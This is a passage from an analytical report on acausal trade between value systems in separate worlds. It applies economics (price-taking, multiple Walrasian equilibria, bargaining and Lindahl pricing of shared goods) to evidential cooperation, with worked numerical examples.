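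### Doubts about the link

A commenter on *Universes can specialize* objected that trade takes place over time, with each side able to affect what it receives later. Nothing done here can change what distant universes produce, the commenter argued, so giving anything up only lowers one's own total. The post's author replied by comparing the situation to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave behind the $1,000 next to it. The author argued that choosing the output of one's decision procedure determines both what one does and what good predictors expect.

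Philosophers have had the same dispute in more general terms. David Lewis objected in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", like an ostrich that feels safer because it isn't looking. Isaacs and Levinstein question this objection in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024). They point out that someone who wants to know how well off she would be after an act need only consider the possible worlds in which she performs it. The relevant probability of any background fact is then its probability given the act, even if the act can't cause it. This explains why the calculation makes sense to evidential decision theorists, but a causal decision theorist can reply that it answers the wrong question.

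Agents who accept the objection don't trade, but their refusal need not stop the others. Treutlein considers a model in which some members of each type cooperate and the rest choose independently. If the same fraction of every type refuses, cooperators have fewer partners, but proportionally fewer agents of their own type bear the costs, so with very many players the balance of gains and losses stays the same. Trade becomes harder if a cooperator thinks refusal is more common among other types than among her own.

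There may also be no fact about how strongly two agents are linked. Treutlein treats the probabilities in a dependency equilibrium as personal beliefs and assumes that everyone shares them, but considers that assumption too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings the beliefs together. Experience may not bring them together, because if Alice keeps everything, no observation can show what Bob would have done if she had given. Two excellent reasoners could therefore agree about everything that actually happens and still disagree about d. They might settle on a common method of estimating it, since both would gain from trading, but each would have to guess which method the other finds natural.

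Disagreement about the link reduces trade even when the traders know they disagree. If Bob considers the link perfect and Alice thinks d is 0.5, the price of a unit in her world rises to 2, and she gives 0.83 units instead of 2.5. If they don't know they disagree, Bob plans on a price of 1 and Alice on a price of 2, so they no longer have common terms.

The most damaging doubt about trade based on similarity is DiGiovanni's suggestion that agents are linked mainly to those who share their values. He applies it to humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. Buhler (2023) argues for a similar view in detail in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, though he later warned that it might not reflect his current views. He argues that two agents need to have seen compatible evidence and process it in similar ways, as well as share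 a decision theory, and that even a difference in mood might break the link. Just as animals that look and behave alike usually share ancestors, Buhler expects linked decisions to come from shared genes, experiences or design, which also shape what agents value.

On this view, most of an agent's closest counterparts want what she wants. The values of the few others would be so hard to predict that trying to help them would probably waste resources. Buhler accepts the theory behind ECL and objects only to acting on it. Oesterheld argues that agents can reason alike and still have different values. But he leaves open how far cooperators would cluster by the strength of their links, and notes that this matters most if the links are especially strong among agents with the same values.

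Buhler acknowledges that the gains might still be large if an agent has an enormous number of counterparts, even if hardly any of them have different values. Treutlein's model gives this reply little support, because multiplying the number of agents also multiplies the losses of the agent's own type.

The earlier test for gains from trade can show how strong the links between types must be. Suppose two types are equally common, each agent's choice is perfectly linked to those of her own type, and her link to the other type is k times as strong. Trade can then benefit both types only if

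k² · y_12 · y_21 > y_11 · y_22

In the widget economy, y_12 · y_21 is 100 times y_11 · y_22, so trade stops once k falls to 1/10. If each world were only twice as good at making what the other type wants, trade would stop at k = 1/2. Traders who can predict strangers accurately would be less affected, because a predictor doesn't have to resemble the agent she predicts. If DiGiovanni is right, most trade between different value systems would therefore depend on prediction, and agents who can't simulate one another would do little of it.

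## Checking whether traders would take prices as given

All the market prices calculated so far rest on the assumption that each trader chooses as if her choice could not change them. Economists usually defend this assumption by appealing to the large number of traders, since a farmer who keeps back one sack of wheat hardly affects its price. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, notes that in an economy with finitely many traders, each one nearly always has some influence on prices. The influence disappears only when the traders form a continuum, in which each is negligible. With only two traders, Alice and Bob's economy is far from a continuum, but a vast universe full of agents might seem close to one.

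### No one to announce the prices

Even negligible traders have to learn the prices. In Walras's account, a person whom economists call the auctioneer proposes them. The lecture notes *The Edgeworth Conjecture* point out that Walras did not believe such a person existed, and that his approach is weak because it doesn't explain how prices form. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, have an "omniscient referee" calculate the prices for their two-person market, and they admit that this is unrealistic. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *Foundations of price dynamics*, also note that in the usual theory traders make rational decisions about quantities, but no one makes a rational decision about prices.

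Each trader in a separate world has to work out the equilibrium from her own beliefs about who exists, what they want and what they own. The traders arrive at the same terms only if their beliefs all lead to the same prices.

How much an owner needs to know depends on the utility functions. In the logarithmic economy, she needs only the measure of each trader's worlds to divide her resources correctly, and doesn't have to know how rich those worlds are or calculate a price. With square-root returns, she also needs to know how rich they are. If world 1 has 10 units and world 2 has 5, owner 2 should give about 2.9 units, but if she believes world 1 also has 5, she gives only 2.5. Alice has to know Bob's endowment too, because at a price of 1 he buys half as many units from her as he owns.

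Foley (2010) points out in *What's wrong with the fundamental existence and welfare theorems?* that when real traders discover prices by dealing with one another, they stop once no further deal would benefit both sides. Where they stop depends on which deals came first, so two people with the same tastes and endowments can end up with different bundles. Unlike in the Walrasian model, preferences and endowments then don't determine the outcome. Traders in separate worlds act once, so the order of deals can't affect their outcome. But real traders also learn what others want from the offers they accept or refuse, while traders in separate worlds have to predict it.

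### What Alice gains by setting the price

Suppose Alice and Bob know everything about each other, but only Bob takes the price as given. Alice can't send him a price. She can, however, adopt the policy of spending one unit on his cause for every r units he spends on hers, and let him choose how much to trade. If Bob can predict her policy, he will respond as he would to a posted price. He then buys 5/(r(1 + r)) units in her world and pays r for each. Each one costs Alice a unit she could have spent on herself, so her utility is

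10 + 5(r − 1)/(r(1 + r))

At a higher price she earns more per unit, but Bob buys fewer units. Her utility is highest when r² − 2r − 1 = 0, which gives r = 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

| | Price r | Units Alice gives | Units Bob gives | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | – | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Both take the price as given | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| Alice sets the price | 2.41 | 0.61 | 1.46 | 10.86 | 3.76 |

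The outcome is no longer Pareto optimal. Bob's cause gets about 4.14 units in total, but only 0.61 are in Alice's world, because units there are so expensive. If the same 4.14 units were split evenly between the two worlds, Bob's utility would be 4.07 and Alice would still have 10.86. Shapley and Shubik also find that when one of their two traders names the price, she does better than under price-taking and the outcome is inefficient.

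If Bob set the price instead, he would choose 1, because Alice would refuse to sell for less and he has no reason to pay more. The price-taking outcome is therefore the one Bob would choose, so a modeler who assumes price-taking here favors Bob.

Alice and Bob might both try to set the price. Treutlein points out that an agent's commitment to respond to others in a certain way may affect what she should expect of them. But if Alice commits to trading only at a price of 2.41 and Bob only at a price of 1, they don't trade.

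### Competition within a world

Alice can charge 2.41 because Bob can't get units in her world from anyone else. The best argument for price-taking is that most sellers will have rivals. *Universes can specialize* gives the example of someone in another universe who wants a particular QR code to exist in ours. Say the code costs 1 unit of resource to make and she would pay up to 100. A sole supplier could ask for nearly 100, but other traders in our universe can make the same code. If one offers it for 90, another can offer it for 80, and so on until the price falls to 1. The suppliers then get none of the surplus, however much the buyer values the code.

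Alice would face the same pressure if the 10 units in her world belonged to several owners, each with her own linear cause and each deciding independently. If these owners compete by naming prices, two of them are enough to bring the price down to 1, since Bob buys from whoever is cheaper. Shapley and Shubik study a milder form of competition, in which each seller names a quantity and the price adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. If one of n sellers offers a little more, the average offer rises by only 1/n of that amount, so a single seller's effect on the price becomes negligible as n grows. Applying their model to Alice's world gives these results:

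| Independent owners in Alice's world | Price of a unit there | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 4.40 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 4.46 |

The rivals must want different things. If two owners hold the same values, whatever Bob spends on one owner's cause benefits the other just as much. Neither gains by taking business from the other, and undercutting each other would only reduce what their shared cause receives.

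They must also be in the same world, or at least offer something that the buyer considers interchangeable. Suppose there are a thousand worlds besides Bob's, each with a single owner who has her own linear cause and decides independently. Because Bob has diminishing returns in every world, a unit in one is a poor substitute for a unit in another. If an owner doubles her price, he still buys a quarter as much from her as before. The best price for each owner is about 2, not much lower than the 2.41 that Alice would charge if hers were the only other world. Bob's utility is then about 71, compared with 100 if all the owners charged 1.

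Adding worlds therefore does little to make their owners price-takers, and having more independent owners within each world does much more. But a world whose inhabitants decide everything by majority vote has only one seller.

### Types as large traders

Treutlein assumes that beliefs, utilities and strategies depend only on an agent's type, and describes players as vessels that any type could inhabit, so only the types matter. Treutlein doesn't discuss price-taking, but the assumption implies that a modeler should judge how large the traders are by type instead of by agent. An agent may control only a billionth of the resources for sale and still be unable to treat the price as independent of her choice, because the other members of her type choose as she does.

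In Shapley and Shubik's model, a seller's influence shrinks as the number of sellers grows, because the others don't change their offers when she changes hers. If all n sellers are of one type, they all change their offers together, so the average offer changes by the full amount instead of 1/n of it, and their best price is 2.41 whether there are ten of them or a billion. Shapley and Shubik note that independent sellers offer more than they would in "monopolistic collusion". Agents of one type can collude without any agreement, and since they share values, they have no conflict of interest that could end the collusion.

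Sellers with different values may collude in the same way if they reason alike. If one supplier of the QR code lowered her price from 100 to 90, that would be evidence that the other supplier was lowering hers too. Each would still expect only half the business, at a lower price, so both keep asking for 100. The same reasoning leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the buyer pays more as a result.

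An imperfect link is enough to limit competition. Suppose that when one of n owners in Alice's world offers a little more, she expects each of the others to increase their offers by a fraction d of that amount. In the quantity model, the owners then behave like

n/(1 + (n − 1)d)

independent sellers. As n grows, this number approaches 1/d. With d = 0.5, even a million owners compete no harder than two independent ones would, and the price of a unit in their world never falls below 1.46.

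This is awkward for trade based on similarity, because traders can compensate each other only through such links. If Bob's decision is good evidence about what owners in a distant world will do, those owners' decisions are probably even better evidence about one another. If such links come from a shared origin, as Buhler expects, they should be more common among inhabitants of the same world. An owner who ignored all such evidence would take prices as given, but she would also have no reason to give anything to Bob. Price-taking is easier to defend when trade is based on prediction, since a buyer can predict many sellers who have little in common.

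The traders might still be small. Treutlein thinks there is likely a continuum of agents with a continuum of value systems. If no single type had much measure, and different types decided independently when they competed, each type might have as little influence on prices as the farmer with her sack of wheat.

Large traders could also decide not to use their power over prices. Oesterheld's argument against looking for ways to give less also applies to holding out for a better price. Suppose two types in separate worlds own 10 units each, and each type's utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts it gets in the two worlds. At market prices, each gives 5 units and has a utility of 4.47. If one gives 3 while the other still gives 5, the first type's utility rises to 4.88. If both give 3, each has 4.38, so two types who expect to make the same choice do better by keeping to the market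 terms. Alice gains nothing from the market terms, so she has no such reason to accept them.

### When several sets of prices clear the market

Suppose now that all the traders take prices as given and have the same picture of all worlds. They may still disagree about the prices, because an economy can have more than one equilibrium. Consider two value systems with adherents in two worlds. The adherents of each value system act together as one trader, and x₁ and x₂ are the units that go to a trader's cause in worlds 1 and 2. The traders' utilities are

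u₁ = x₁ − x₂⁻⁸/8

u₂ = −x₁⁻⁸/8 + x₂

Each trader has constant returns in one world and sharply diminishing returns in the other. Trader 1 owns 2 units in world 1 and c units in world 2, and trader 2 owns c units in world 1 and 2 units in world 2, where c = 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9) (about 0.77). This economy is a standard textbook case, which *Example.MWG.15.B.2* (Li, 2020) attributes to *Microeconomic Theory* (Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, 1995).

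Let p be the price of a unit in world 1, measured in units of world 2. Trader 1 then wants p^(1/9) units in world 2, and trader 2 wants p^(−1/9) units in world 1. Each spends the rest of her wealth in the world where she has constant returns. The market clears when

p^(1/9) − p^(8/9) + c(p − 1) = 0

This holds at three prices:

| Price p | Units trader 1 gives in world 1 | Units trader 2 gives in world 2 | Trader 1's utility | Trader 2's utility |
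|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 1.46 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 1.46 |

Without trade, each would have a utility of 1.01, so both gain at all three prices. Trader 1 prefers a price of 2, because most of what she owns is in world 1, and trader 2 prefers a price of 1/2. All three outcomes are Pareto optimal. If each trader plans on the price she likes best, each gives 0.15 units and has a utility of 1.61. Both then do a little worse than at a price of 1, and well below the 1.78 each expected.

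The traders might choose a price of 1 because it treats them equally, or they might imagine an auctioneer who raises the price of whatever is in short supply. If p starts slightly above 1, the traders want more units in world 1 than exist, so the auctioneer raises p until it reaches 2; if p starts slightly below 1, it falls to 1/2. A trader who looks for a symmetrical outcome and one who imagines the auctioneer will therefore disagree, even if neither makes a mistake. Li's software for the example also requires a starting price, and its documentation has examples with three different ones.

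Multiple equilibria don't require such odd utility functions or unequal endowments. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024) describes an example by Toda and Walsh in which two traders own the same things and differ only in their mirror-image weights on two goods. With a weight of 1/10, there are again three equilibria. *Theory of General Economic Equilibrium* (2020) points out that an economy can have several equilibria even with a continuum of traders, where each trader is negligible.

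When there are at least three goods, a modeler can't always select an equilibrium by starting from a simpler economy on which everyone agrees, gradually changing it into the actual one and following the equilibrium price as it moves. Loi and Matta (2026) show this in *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* by constructing an economy in which preferences and total resources stay fixed while three consumers' endowments change gradually and then return to what they were. Following certain equilibrium prices through these changes leads to a different equilibrium of the original economy. Two traders who start from the same simple economy could therefore arrive at different prices if they take different routes. Loi and Matta don't claim that this is common, and they prove that it can't happen with only two goods. If each world's resource is one good, it could happen with as few as three worlds.

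### Reaching market prices by bargaining

Even two large traders might arrive at Walrasian terms if they bargain in the right way. In *Competitive bargaining equilibrium*, Dávila and Eeckhout (2008) study two traders who take turns proposing a price and a maximum quantity. The other trader can accept and choose how much to trade, up to the maximum, or refuse and make her own proposal in the next period. Delay makes any deal worth less to both.

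Dávila and Eeckhout look for equilibria in which each trader follows the same strategy whatever has happened before. They prove that as the traders become more patient, the outcomes of these equilibria can converge only to Walrasian ones, even though both traders know that they influence the price. The outcome depends only on preferences and endowments, whereas in most models with alternating offers the more patient trader gets the larger share.

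The result depends on letting the person who accepts a price choose the quantity, so that no one can make her trade more than she wants at that price. If neither trader loses anything by waiting, both traders' proposals must lead to the same efficient allocation. If one of them wanted to trade more at the price implied by that allocation, the other would already be trading more than she wants, which the rules prevent. Each must therefore be trading exactly as much as she wants at a common price, so the outcome is a Walrasian equilibrium.

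The maximum quantity is also essential. In an example by Dávila and Eeckhout, both traders have the utility function √(x₁x₂). One owns 0.9 units of good 1 and 0.3 of good 2, and the other owns 0.1 and 0.7. The Walrasian price is 1 and gives them utilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If they bargain over the price alone, there is also an equilibrium in which one always proposes a price of 1.75 and the other always proposes 1.33. Their utilities are then about 0.65 and 0.33, which add up to 0.98, while the utilities from any efficient split add up to 1. Neither trader can propose a specific trade that both would prefer, because the other can buy as much as he wants at whatever price she names. Dávila and Eeckhout show that almost all economies of the kind they study have an inefficient equilibrium like this when there is no maximum.

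Traders who can predict each other could do without most of the messages in this procedure. Each can work out what the other would propose, and how much the other would choose to trade if she accepted a proposal. In equilibrium the first proposal is accepted immediately, so no one refuses or waits. But the equilibrium still depends on what each would do after refusing a bad proposal, so the traders have to predict these hypothetical rounds too. The lack of a common clock matters less, because the result concerns traders who lose almost nothing by waiting.

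Traders who rely on similarity can't respond to each other's proposals. They can only imagine the bargaining, calculate where it would end and act on the result, much as Treutlein suggests using hypothetical bargaining to choose a compromise. This works only if they imagine the same rules, because a trader who imagines bargaining over prices alone may expect quite different terms from one who includes maximum quantities. Traders who can talk might agree on the rules first, or inherit them from local custom, but Dávila and Eeckhout's procedure doesn't give traders who can't talk another way to arrive at the same rules.

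Gale's better-known argument for Walrasian prices depends even more on contact between traders. In his model, a continuum of traders meet in random pairs, and each can refuse poor terms because she may later meet someone who offers better ones. Dávila and Eeckhout note that this argument doesn't work with only two traders.

Dávila and Eeckhout's theorem doesn't cover Alice and Bob either. It assumes that each trader owns some of every good and strictly prefers mixtures to extremes, whereas Alice owns nothing in Bob's world and has linear returns. A value system with adherents in every world could meet the first condition, and diminishing returns would help it meet the second. The theorem also requires smooth utility functions. When one trader wants two goods in fixed proportions, Dávila and Eeckhout find a continuum of bargaining outcomes, even though the economy has only one Walrasian equilibrium.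 If there are several Walrasian equilibria, infinitely patient traders could reach any of them by bargaining, so they would still need some other way to choose among them.

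## Pricing goods that several value systems want

In the economies priced so far, each use of a resource served only one value system. Many uses would not be rival in this sense. Reducing suffering in world 1, for example, may serve a thousand value systems, even if they share no other goal.

*Universes can specialize* uses the term "compromise goods" for things that suit several value systems. These might come from preferences that are easy to satisfy together because they leave most of what a world contains open. For example, someone who dislikes suffering and wants people to have fairly happy and meaningful lives can accept many different worlds. Compromise goods might also come from preferences that look rigid, such as wanting as many paperclips or as many staples as possible. The author doubts there is much room for compromise between those, but reports that others disagree. Emery Cooper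 expects compromise goods to matter because many values concern groups of complex minds. Such values are partly compatible, and the resources used to create the minds can count towards several of them at once.

### Why a single price fails

Traders 1 and 2 each own one unit of resource. If a trader spends a unit on her own good, she gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If she spends it on a shared good, such as relieving suffering, each of them gets 0.6. (This and the other worked cases in this section are this report's own, except where the text credits a source.)

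Each unit of any good costs one unit of resource. A trader who buys alone can get a value of 1 from her own good or 0.6 from the shared one, so she buys her own, and both traders end up with 1. If both had bought the shared good, each would have got 1.2 from the two units. The single price leads to the worse outcome because it charges one buyer the full cost of a good that benefits both traders.

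Personalized prices, also called Lindahl prices after the economist Erik Lindahl, are set separately for each beneficiary. Buyers of private goods all face the same prices and choose different quantities, while buyers of public goods all get the same quantities and face different prices (*Fisher Meets Lindahl*, 2025). In a Lindahl equilibrium, the personalized prices of a unit add up to its cost. The equilibrium's distinctive property, according to *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025), is that every buyer asks for exactly the same bundle at these prices.

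If each trader pays 0.5 for a unit of the shared good, she can afford two units, which are worth 1.2 to her. Spending the same amount on her own good would give her only 1. Both traders therefore ask for two units, which takes exactly the two units of resource they own between them. Other prices don't work. At 0.55 and 0.45, for example, the traders would ask for different amounts of the shared good, 1.82 units for trader 1 and 2.22 for trader 2.

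Now suppose a unit of the shared good is worth 0.7 to trader 1 and 0.4 to trader 2. The total is 1.1, so the good is still worth its cost. But at equal prices of 0.5, trader 1 wants two units and trader 2 wants none, because two units would give her only 0.8, while spending the same amount on her own good gives her 1. She will buy the shared good only if her price is 0.4 or less, so trader 1 must pay at least 0.6.

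Suppose the shared good is priced at 0.6 per unit for trader 1 and 0.4 for trader 2. Trader 1 spends her whole unit of resource on it and asks for 1.67 units, which are worth about 1.17 to her. Trader 2 gets the same return from either good, so she is willing to ask for 1.67 units too. She spends 0.67 on them and the remaining 0.33 on her own good, for a total value of 1.00.

Trader 2 gains nothing because the price settles at the rate where Trader 2 is indifferent to trading, as it did for Alice when she traded with Bob. The outcome is still Pareto optimal. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* notes that Lindahl equilibria are efficient and in the core, at least in a weak sense. According to *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020), when everyone has the same income, Lindahl equilibria give the same payoffs as a set of bargaining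 outcomes that includes the Nash bargaining solution.

Personalized prices also depend on wealth. Suppose each unit of the shared good is again worth 0.6 to each trader, but trader 1 owns 1.2 units of resource and trader 2 owns 0.8. At prices of 0.6 for trader 1 and 0.4 for trader 2, both ask for two units and get a value of 1.2. Trader 1 gets no more than it could alone, while trader 2 gets 50% more. The modeler's choice of endowments therefore matters as much for shared goods as for private ones.

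### Many beneficiaries with small shares

If n traders each own one unit of resource, and a unit of the shared good is worth v to each of them, each pays 1/n per unit. When everyone funds the good, each trader gets nv instead of 1. The gain can therefore be large if each trader values the good highly or if very many traders value it a little.

Forethought gives an example of each. In the first, one person who values pleasure and another who values freedom might create societies that are nearly ideal by both standards, but with only two traders this can at most double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, which Forethought doesn't expect to exist in most cases. In the second, each of a million people values a shared good only a thousandth as much as simulations of herself. If they all fund the shared good, each gets a thousand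 times as much value as she would from funding her own simulations. In market terms, each pays a millionth of the cost of every unit.

Forethought observes that people today tend to spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared causes, however much good the money could do. Even a low personalized price would not lead such people to spend more.

Forethought argues that cooperation based on similarity is especially well suited to shared goods, because it removes the incentive to let others provide them. In its account, an agent's choice depends on how many linked agents want the shared good compared with how many want her private one.

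The strength of the links matters as well. Suppose n types are equally common, each agent's choice is perfectly linked to those of her own type, and her link to every other type is k times as strong. Funding the shared good is then better for her if

v · (1 + (n − 1)k) > 1

With two types and v = 0.6, k must exceed 2/3. With a million types and v = 0.001, k only needs to exceed about 0.1%, because each additional type that wants the good increases the benefit without requiring any further sacrifice.

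This partly answers Buhler's doubt that an agent has many linked partners with different values, because partners who fund a shared good need only have values that differ partly. Forethought's writers disagree about how closely values and decision procedures correlate, and so about how large the gains would be.

### Hidden valuations

*Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) credits Paul Samuelson with pointing out that public goods give people an incentive to misrepresent their preferences. In the second case above, trader 2 really gets 0.4 from a unit of the shared good. If she convinces everyone that she gets only 0.31, her price falls to 0.31 and trader 1's rises to 0.69. They then fund 1.45 units. Trader 2 gets about 1.13 instead of 1.00, and trader 1 gets about 1.01 instead of 1.17.

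Trader 1 can also understate her benefit from the shared good. If she claims 0.65 while trader 2 claims 0.31, the claims add up to 0.96, and the good appears not to be worth its cost. Nobody funds it, and each trader is left with 1.

Traders in separate worlds don't report anything to each other. If trader 1 can simulate trader 2 accurately, she can find out what trader 2 values, and a false claim would achieve nothing. Forethought describes a subtler way to avoid contributing, in which an agent who foresees that others will look at her values changes them so that she really stops caring about the shared good. The others would then fund it without her, which is what she originally wanted. But the other agents have the same incentive, and if they all change their values, nobody funds the good.

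The deal's designer could commit to including everyone who ever cared about the good. Forethought worries that this would start a race between designers and funders to commit first. A sufficiently accurate predictor might avoid the problem by considering a trader's history as well as her final values, and treating a deliberate change of values as a refusal to pay. Accurate prediction therefore prevents ordinary misreporting, but it prevents strategic changes of values only if it covers the time before the trader made them.

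When traders predict each other's values less accurately, the problem becomes mistakes rather than lies. If trader 2 gets 0.4 from the shared good but trader 1 estimates 0.25, trader 1 wrongly concludes that the good isn't worth funding. Humans would have to rely on such estimates.

### One buyer at each price

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's values wouldn't be enough to make the traders accept Lindahl prices. Each of Arrow's labelled copies of goods needs its own price. Anyone's consumption can affect everyone, so n people and m ordinary goods give n²m copies, or 100,000 for a hundred people and ten goods. Each copy has exactly one buyer and one seller, so Arrow concludes that even if an equilibrium exists, no competitive force would bring the traders to it.

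Arrow illustrates this with a lighthouse. Suppose the keeper knows exactly when each ship will need the light, and only one ship is ever within range. The keeper can switch off the light whenever a ship that hasn't paid approaches, so neither ignorance nor freeloading is a problem. But with only one keeper and one ship, nothing determines what the ship should pay. If bargaining is costly, he adds, it may be most efficient to offer the light for free.

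Traders can learn what the keeper knows through prediction, but they still have no competitors. Without pretending that the shared good gives her only 0.31, trader 2 can adopt the policy of paying 0.31 per unit if trader 1 pays 0.69, and nothing otherwise. Trader 1 gains slightly by accepting, but he could instead adopt the policy of paying at most 0.6. Any price for trader 2 from 0.3 to 0.4 can leave both at least as well off as they would be alone. If they insist on incompatible prices, they get nothing from the shared good.

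Independent owners within a world can compete to supply the shared good, which keeps its total cost down. This competition can't settle how the beneficiaries divide that cost, because each beneficiary's share is a separate price with only one buyer. For example, only trader 2 can pay the share for trader 2's use. Adding beneficiaries doesn't make the division more competitive, since each one adds another single-buyer price.

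The lighthouse keeper can also exclude those who don't pay, which distant traders can't do. Relieving suffering in world 1 benefits every value system that wants it relieved, including those that contributed nothing. Suppose a thousand traders each own one unit of resource, and each unit spent on the shared good gives every trader 0.01. If all of them fund the good, each gets 10. If one keeps her unit, which is worth 1 to her, while the other 999 fund the good, she gets 10.99.

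The others could prevent this by contributing to the good only if everyone does. But then one refusal, or one mistaken prediction of a refusal, would cut each trader's payoff from 10 to 1. Forethought considers such all-or-nothing contracts too brittle for ordinary people, though it thinks they might work among perfectly rational agents whose preferences others can read. Similarity between traders gives each a better reason to contribute. If a trader's refusal means that everyone refuses, she expects refusing to get her 1 rather than 10.99. However, similarity doesn't determine how large her share should be when the traders value the good differently.

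### When cooperation harms a third trader

Two traders who fund a good they both want may leave someone else worse off. In an example from Treutlein, traders 1 and 2 each have a goal of their own and a shared goal. Trader 3 benefits when the other two pursue their own goals, but gets nothing from the shared one. She also makes 5 for herself in every case.

| What traders 1 and 2 do | Trader 1 gets | Trader 2 gets | Trader 3 gets |
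|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their own goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Pursue the shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Choose an option that also suits trader 3 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Everyone prefers the last option to no cooperation, but traders 1 and 2 can get 8 each without trader 3's help. Treutlein shows that no feasible outcome gives them 8 each and trader 3 the 15 she had before. So if a deal protects trader 3, the other two could improve on it by leaving her out. If the only personalized prices are those that traders 1 and 2 pay for their shared goal, they get 8 each and trader 3 gets 5, because nobody pays for what she loses.

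The missing market is for the side effects that the others' uses of their worlds have on trader 3. Each use would also need a price for her, which she would pay for uses that benefit her. If traders 1 and 2 moved from the shared goal to the last option, they would lose only 2 each and she would gain 12, but she has nothing to pay them with, since no use of her own world benefits either of them. Suppose she could instead use it to make 2.5 for each of them, giving up the 5 she makes for herself, and they chose the last option in return. They would then get 8.5 each and she would get 12, so all three would be better off than if traders 1 and 2 pursued the shared goal without her.

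A modeler could also give trader 3 a right to the 15 she gets without cooperation, so that the others would have to buy her consent. The others would then do best by devoting five sixths of their resources to the last option and the rest to the shared goal, which gives them 6.33 each and her 15. Creating the missing market therefore requires deciding who owns the side effects, and that decision changes trader 3's payoff by 10.

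Treutlein considers the example a strong argument against using the outcome without any cooperation as the disagreement point. In market terms, trader 3 owns only the 5 she makes for herself, and she gets the other 10 only if the others fail to cooperate.

Forethought acknowledges that groups might fund things that others dislike, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. It doesn't expect this to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But trader 3 doesn't oppose the shared goal. She loses only because the others stop doing something she happened to like, so this kind of harm can occur even when no one's values conflict.

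### Traders who care about what others consume

Economists have studied a related problem in ordinary markets, where people may care about one another's consumption out of kindness, envy or a sense of fairness. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, show that whether these concerns affect what people buy depends on a separability condition. A person meets the condition if how she ranks bundles for herself doesn't depend on what other people consume or could afford. She may pity her neighbour, as long as her pity doesn't change whether she prefers apples to pears. This condition differs from additive separability, which concerns contributions from different worlds.

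A trader who cares about others still behaves as if she were selfish if her preferences are separable and she always wants more for herself. Her purchases then depend only on prices and her own income. When every trader is like this, the market has the same equilibria as it would if they kept their tastes but didn't care about each other, so nobody could tell from their purchases whether they do.

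The two markets can differ greatly in how well they serve people. The first welfare theorem generally fails when traders care about others. In a 2009 version of the paper, Dufwenberg and colleagues give the example of two potential donors who both want a third person to have more. Suppose each donor has one unit, and values a unit in the third person's hands two thirds as much as one in her own. Acting alone, neither gives anything, since she would lose 1 and gain 2/3. Yet if both gave everything, each would have 4/3 instead of 1. This is nearly the same as the case of the shared good worth 0.6 to each trader.

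The second welfare theorem still holds if people care only about the final allocation and any additional resources could be divided so that everyone gains. Dufwenberg and colleagues show what can happen without the second condition, using a "hateful society" of two people who each dislike the other's well-being twice as much as they value their own. Throwing away everything they own is Pareto optimal, since neither could gain without the other losing. Dufwenberg and colleagues also consider people who care about what others could afford rather than what others consume. Among such people, a market equilibrium is efficient at its own prices exactly when no redistribution of income would benefit everyone.

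These results don't transfer directly to a trader who cares only about how worlds are used, because she has no consumption of her own to rank separately. The nearest equivalent to her consumption is the set of uses she buys. If nobody else wants those uses, she is an ordinary consumer and the standard theorems still apply. If others want them too, she benefits as much from their purchases as from her own.

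With constant returns, a trader's preferences are still separable. In the first worked case, each unit of the shared good adds 0.6 to her utility, however much of it the other trader buys. The as-if-selfish result then correctly implies that she buys only her own good. Both traders end up with a utility of 1, when they could each have had 1.2 by both buying the shared good.

Separability fails when the shared good has diminishing returns. Suppose each trader still gets 1 from a unit of her own good, but g units of the shared good give her √g. At a price of 1, a trader who buys alone wants a quarter of a unit. If the other trader has already bought that much, she wants none, so she can't decide how much to buy without knowing how much the other will buy. This happens even if contributions from different worlds add up, because both traders are buying the same good in the same world.

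Heidhues and Riedel (2011), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, likewise find that demand and equilibrium depend on people's social preferences when there are public goods. They add that people with such preferences typically don't behave as if they were selfish when they face uncertainty, and traders in separate worlds can hardly avoid uncertainty. A modeler therefore usually can't compute prices when traders' values overlap by assuming that each trader cares only about what she buys.

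Personalized prices still work in the square-root case. If each trader pays 0.5 per unit, both want one whole unit of the shared good, and each gets 1.5, compared with an average of about 1.38 when they buy separately at a price of 1. *When Do Markets Work?* (2026) similarly finds that personalized prices for other people's consumption restore efficiency in a market where consumers affect one another, provided the effects are small enough.

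The surviving version of the second welfare theorem is less useful between worlds, where nobody can redistribute wealth. A modeler can assume different endowments instead, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that trade from them will be efficient. In the example of the two donors, it is efficient for the third person to have everything, but that outcome is an equilibrium only if she owns everything from the start.

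## Comparing the market outcome with bargaining and a shared objective

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximize a single compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their value systems' utilities, instead of using prices and budgets to settle what each trader gets. Each cooperator uses her own world for whatever adds most to that sum. Nobody keeps accounts or owes anyone anything, so the word "trade" fits only loosely. Some people who find the market analogy useful still suspect that Oesterheld's description is more accurate.

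### One objective for everyone

Oesterheld bases the weighted sum on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem applies if the compromise function ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does. The function must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of the cooperators' utilities, with no negative weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on her own utility.

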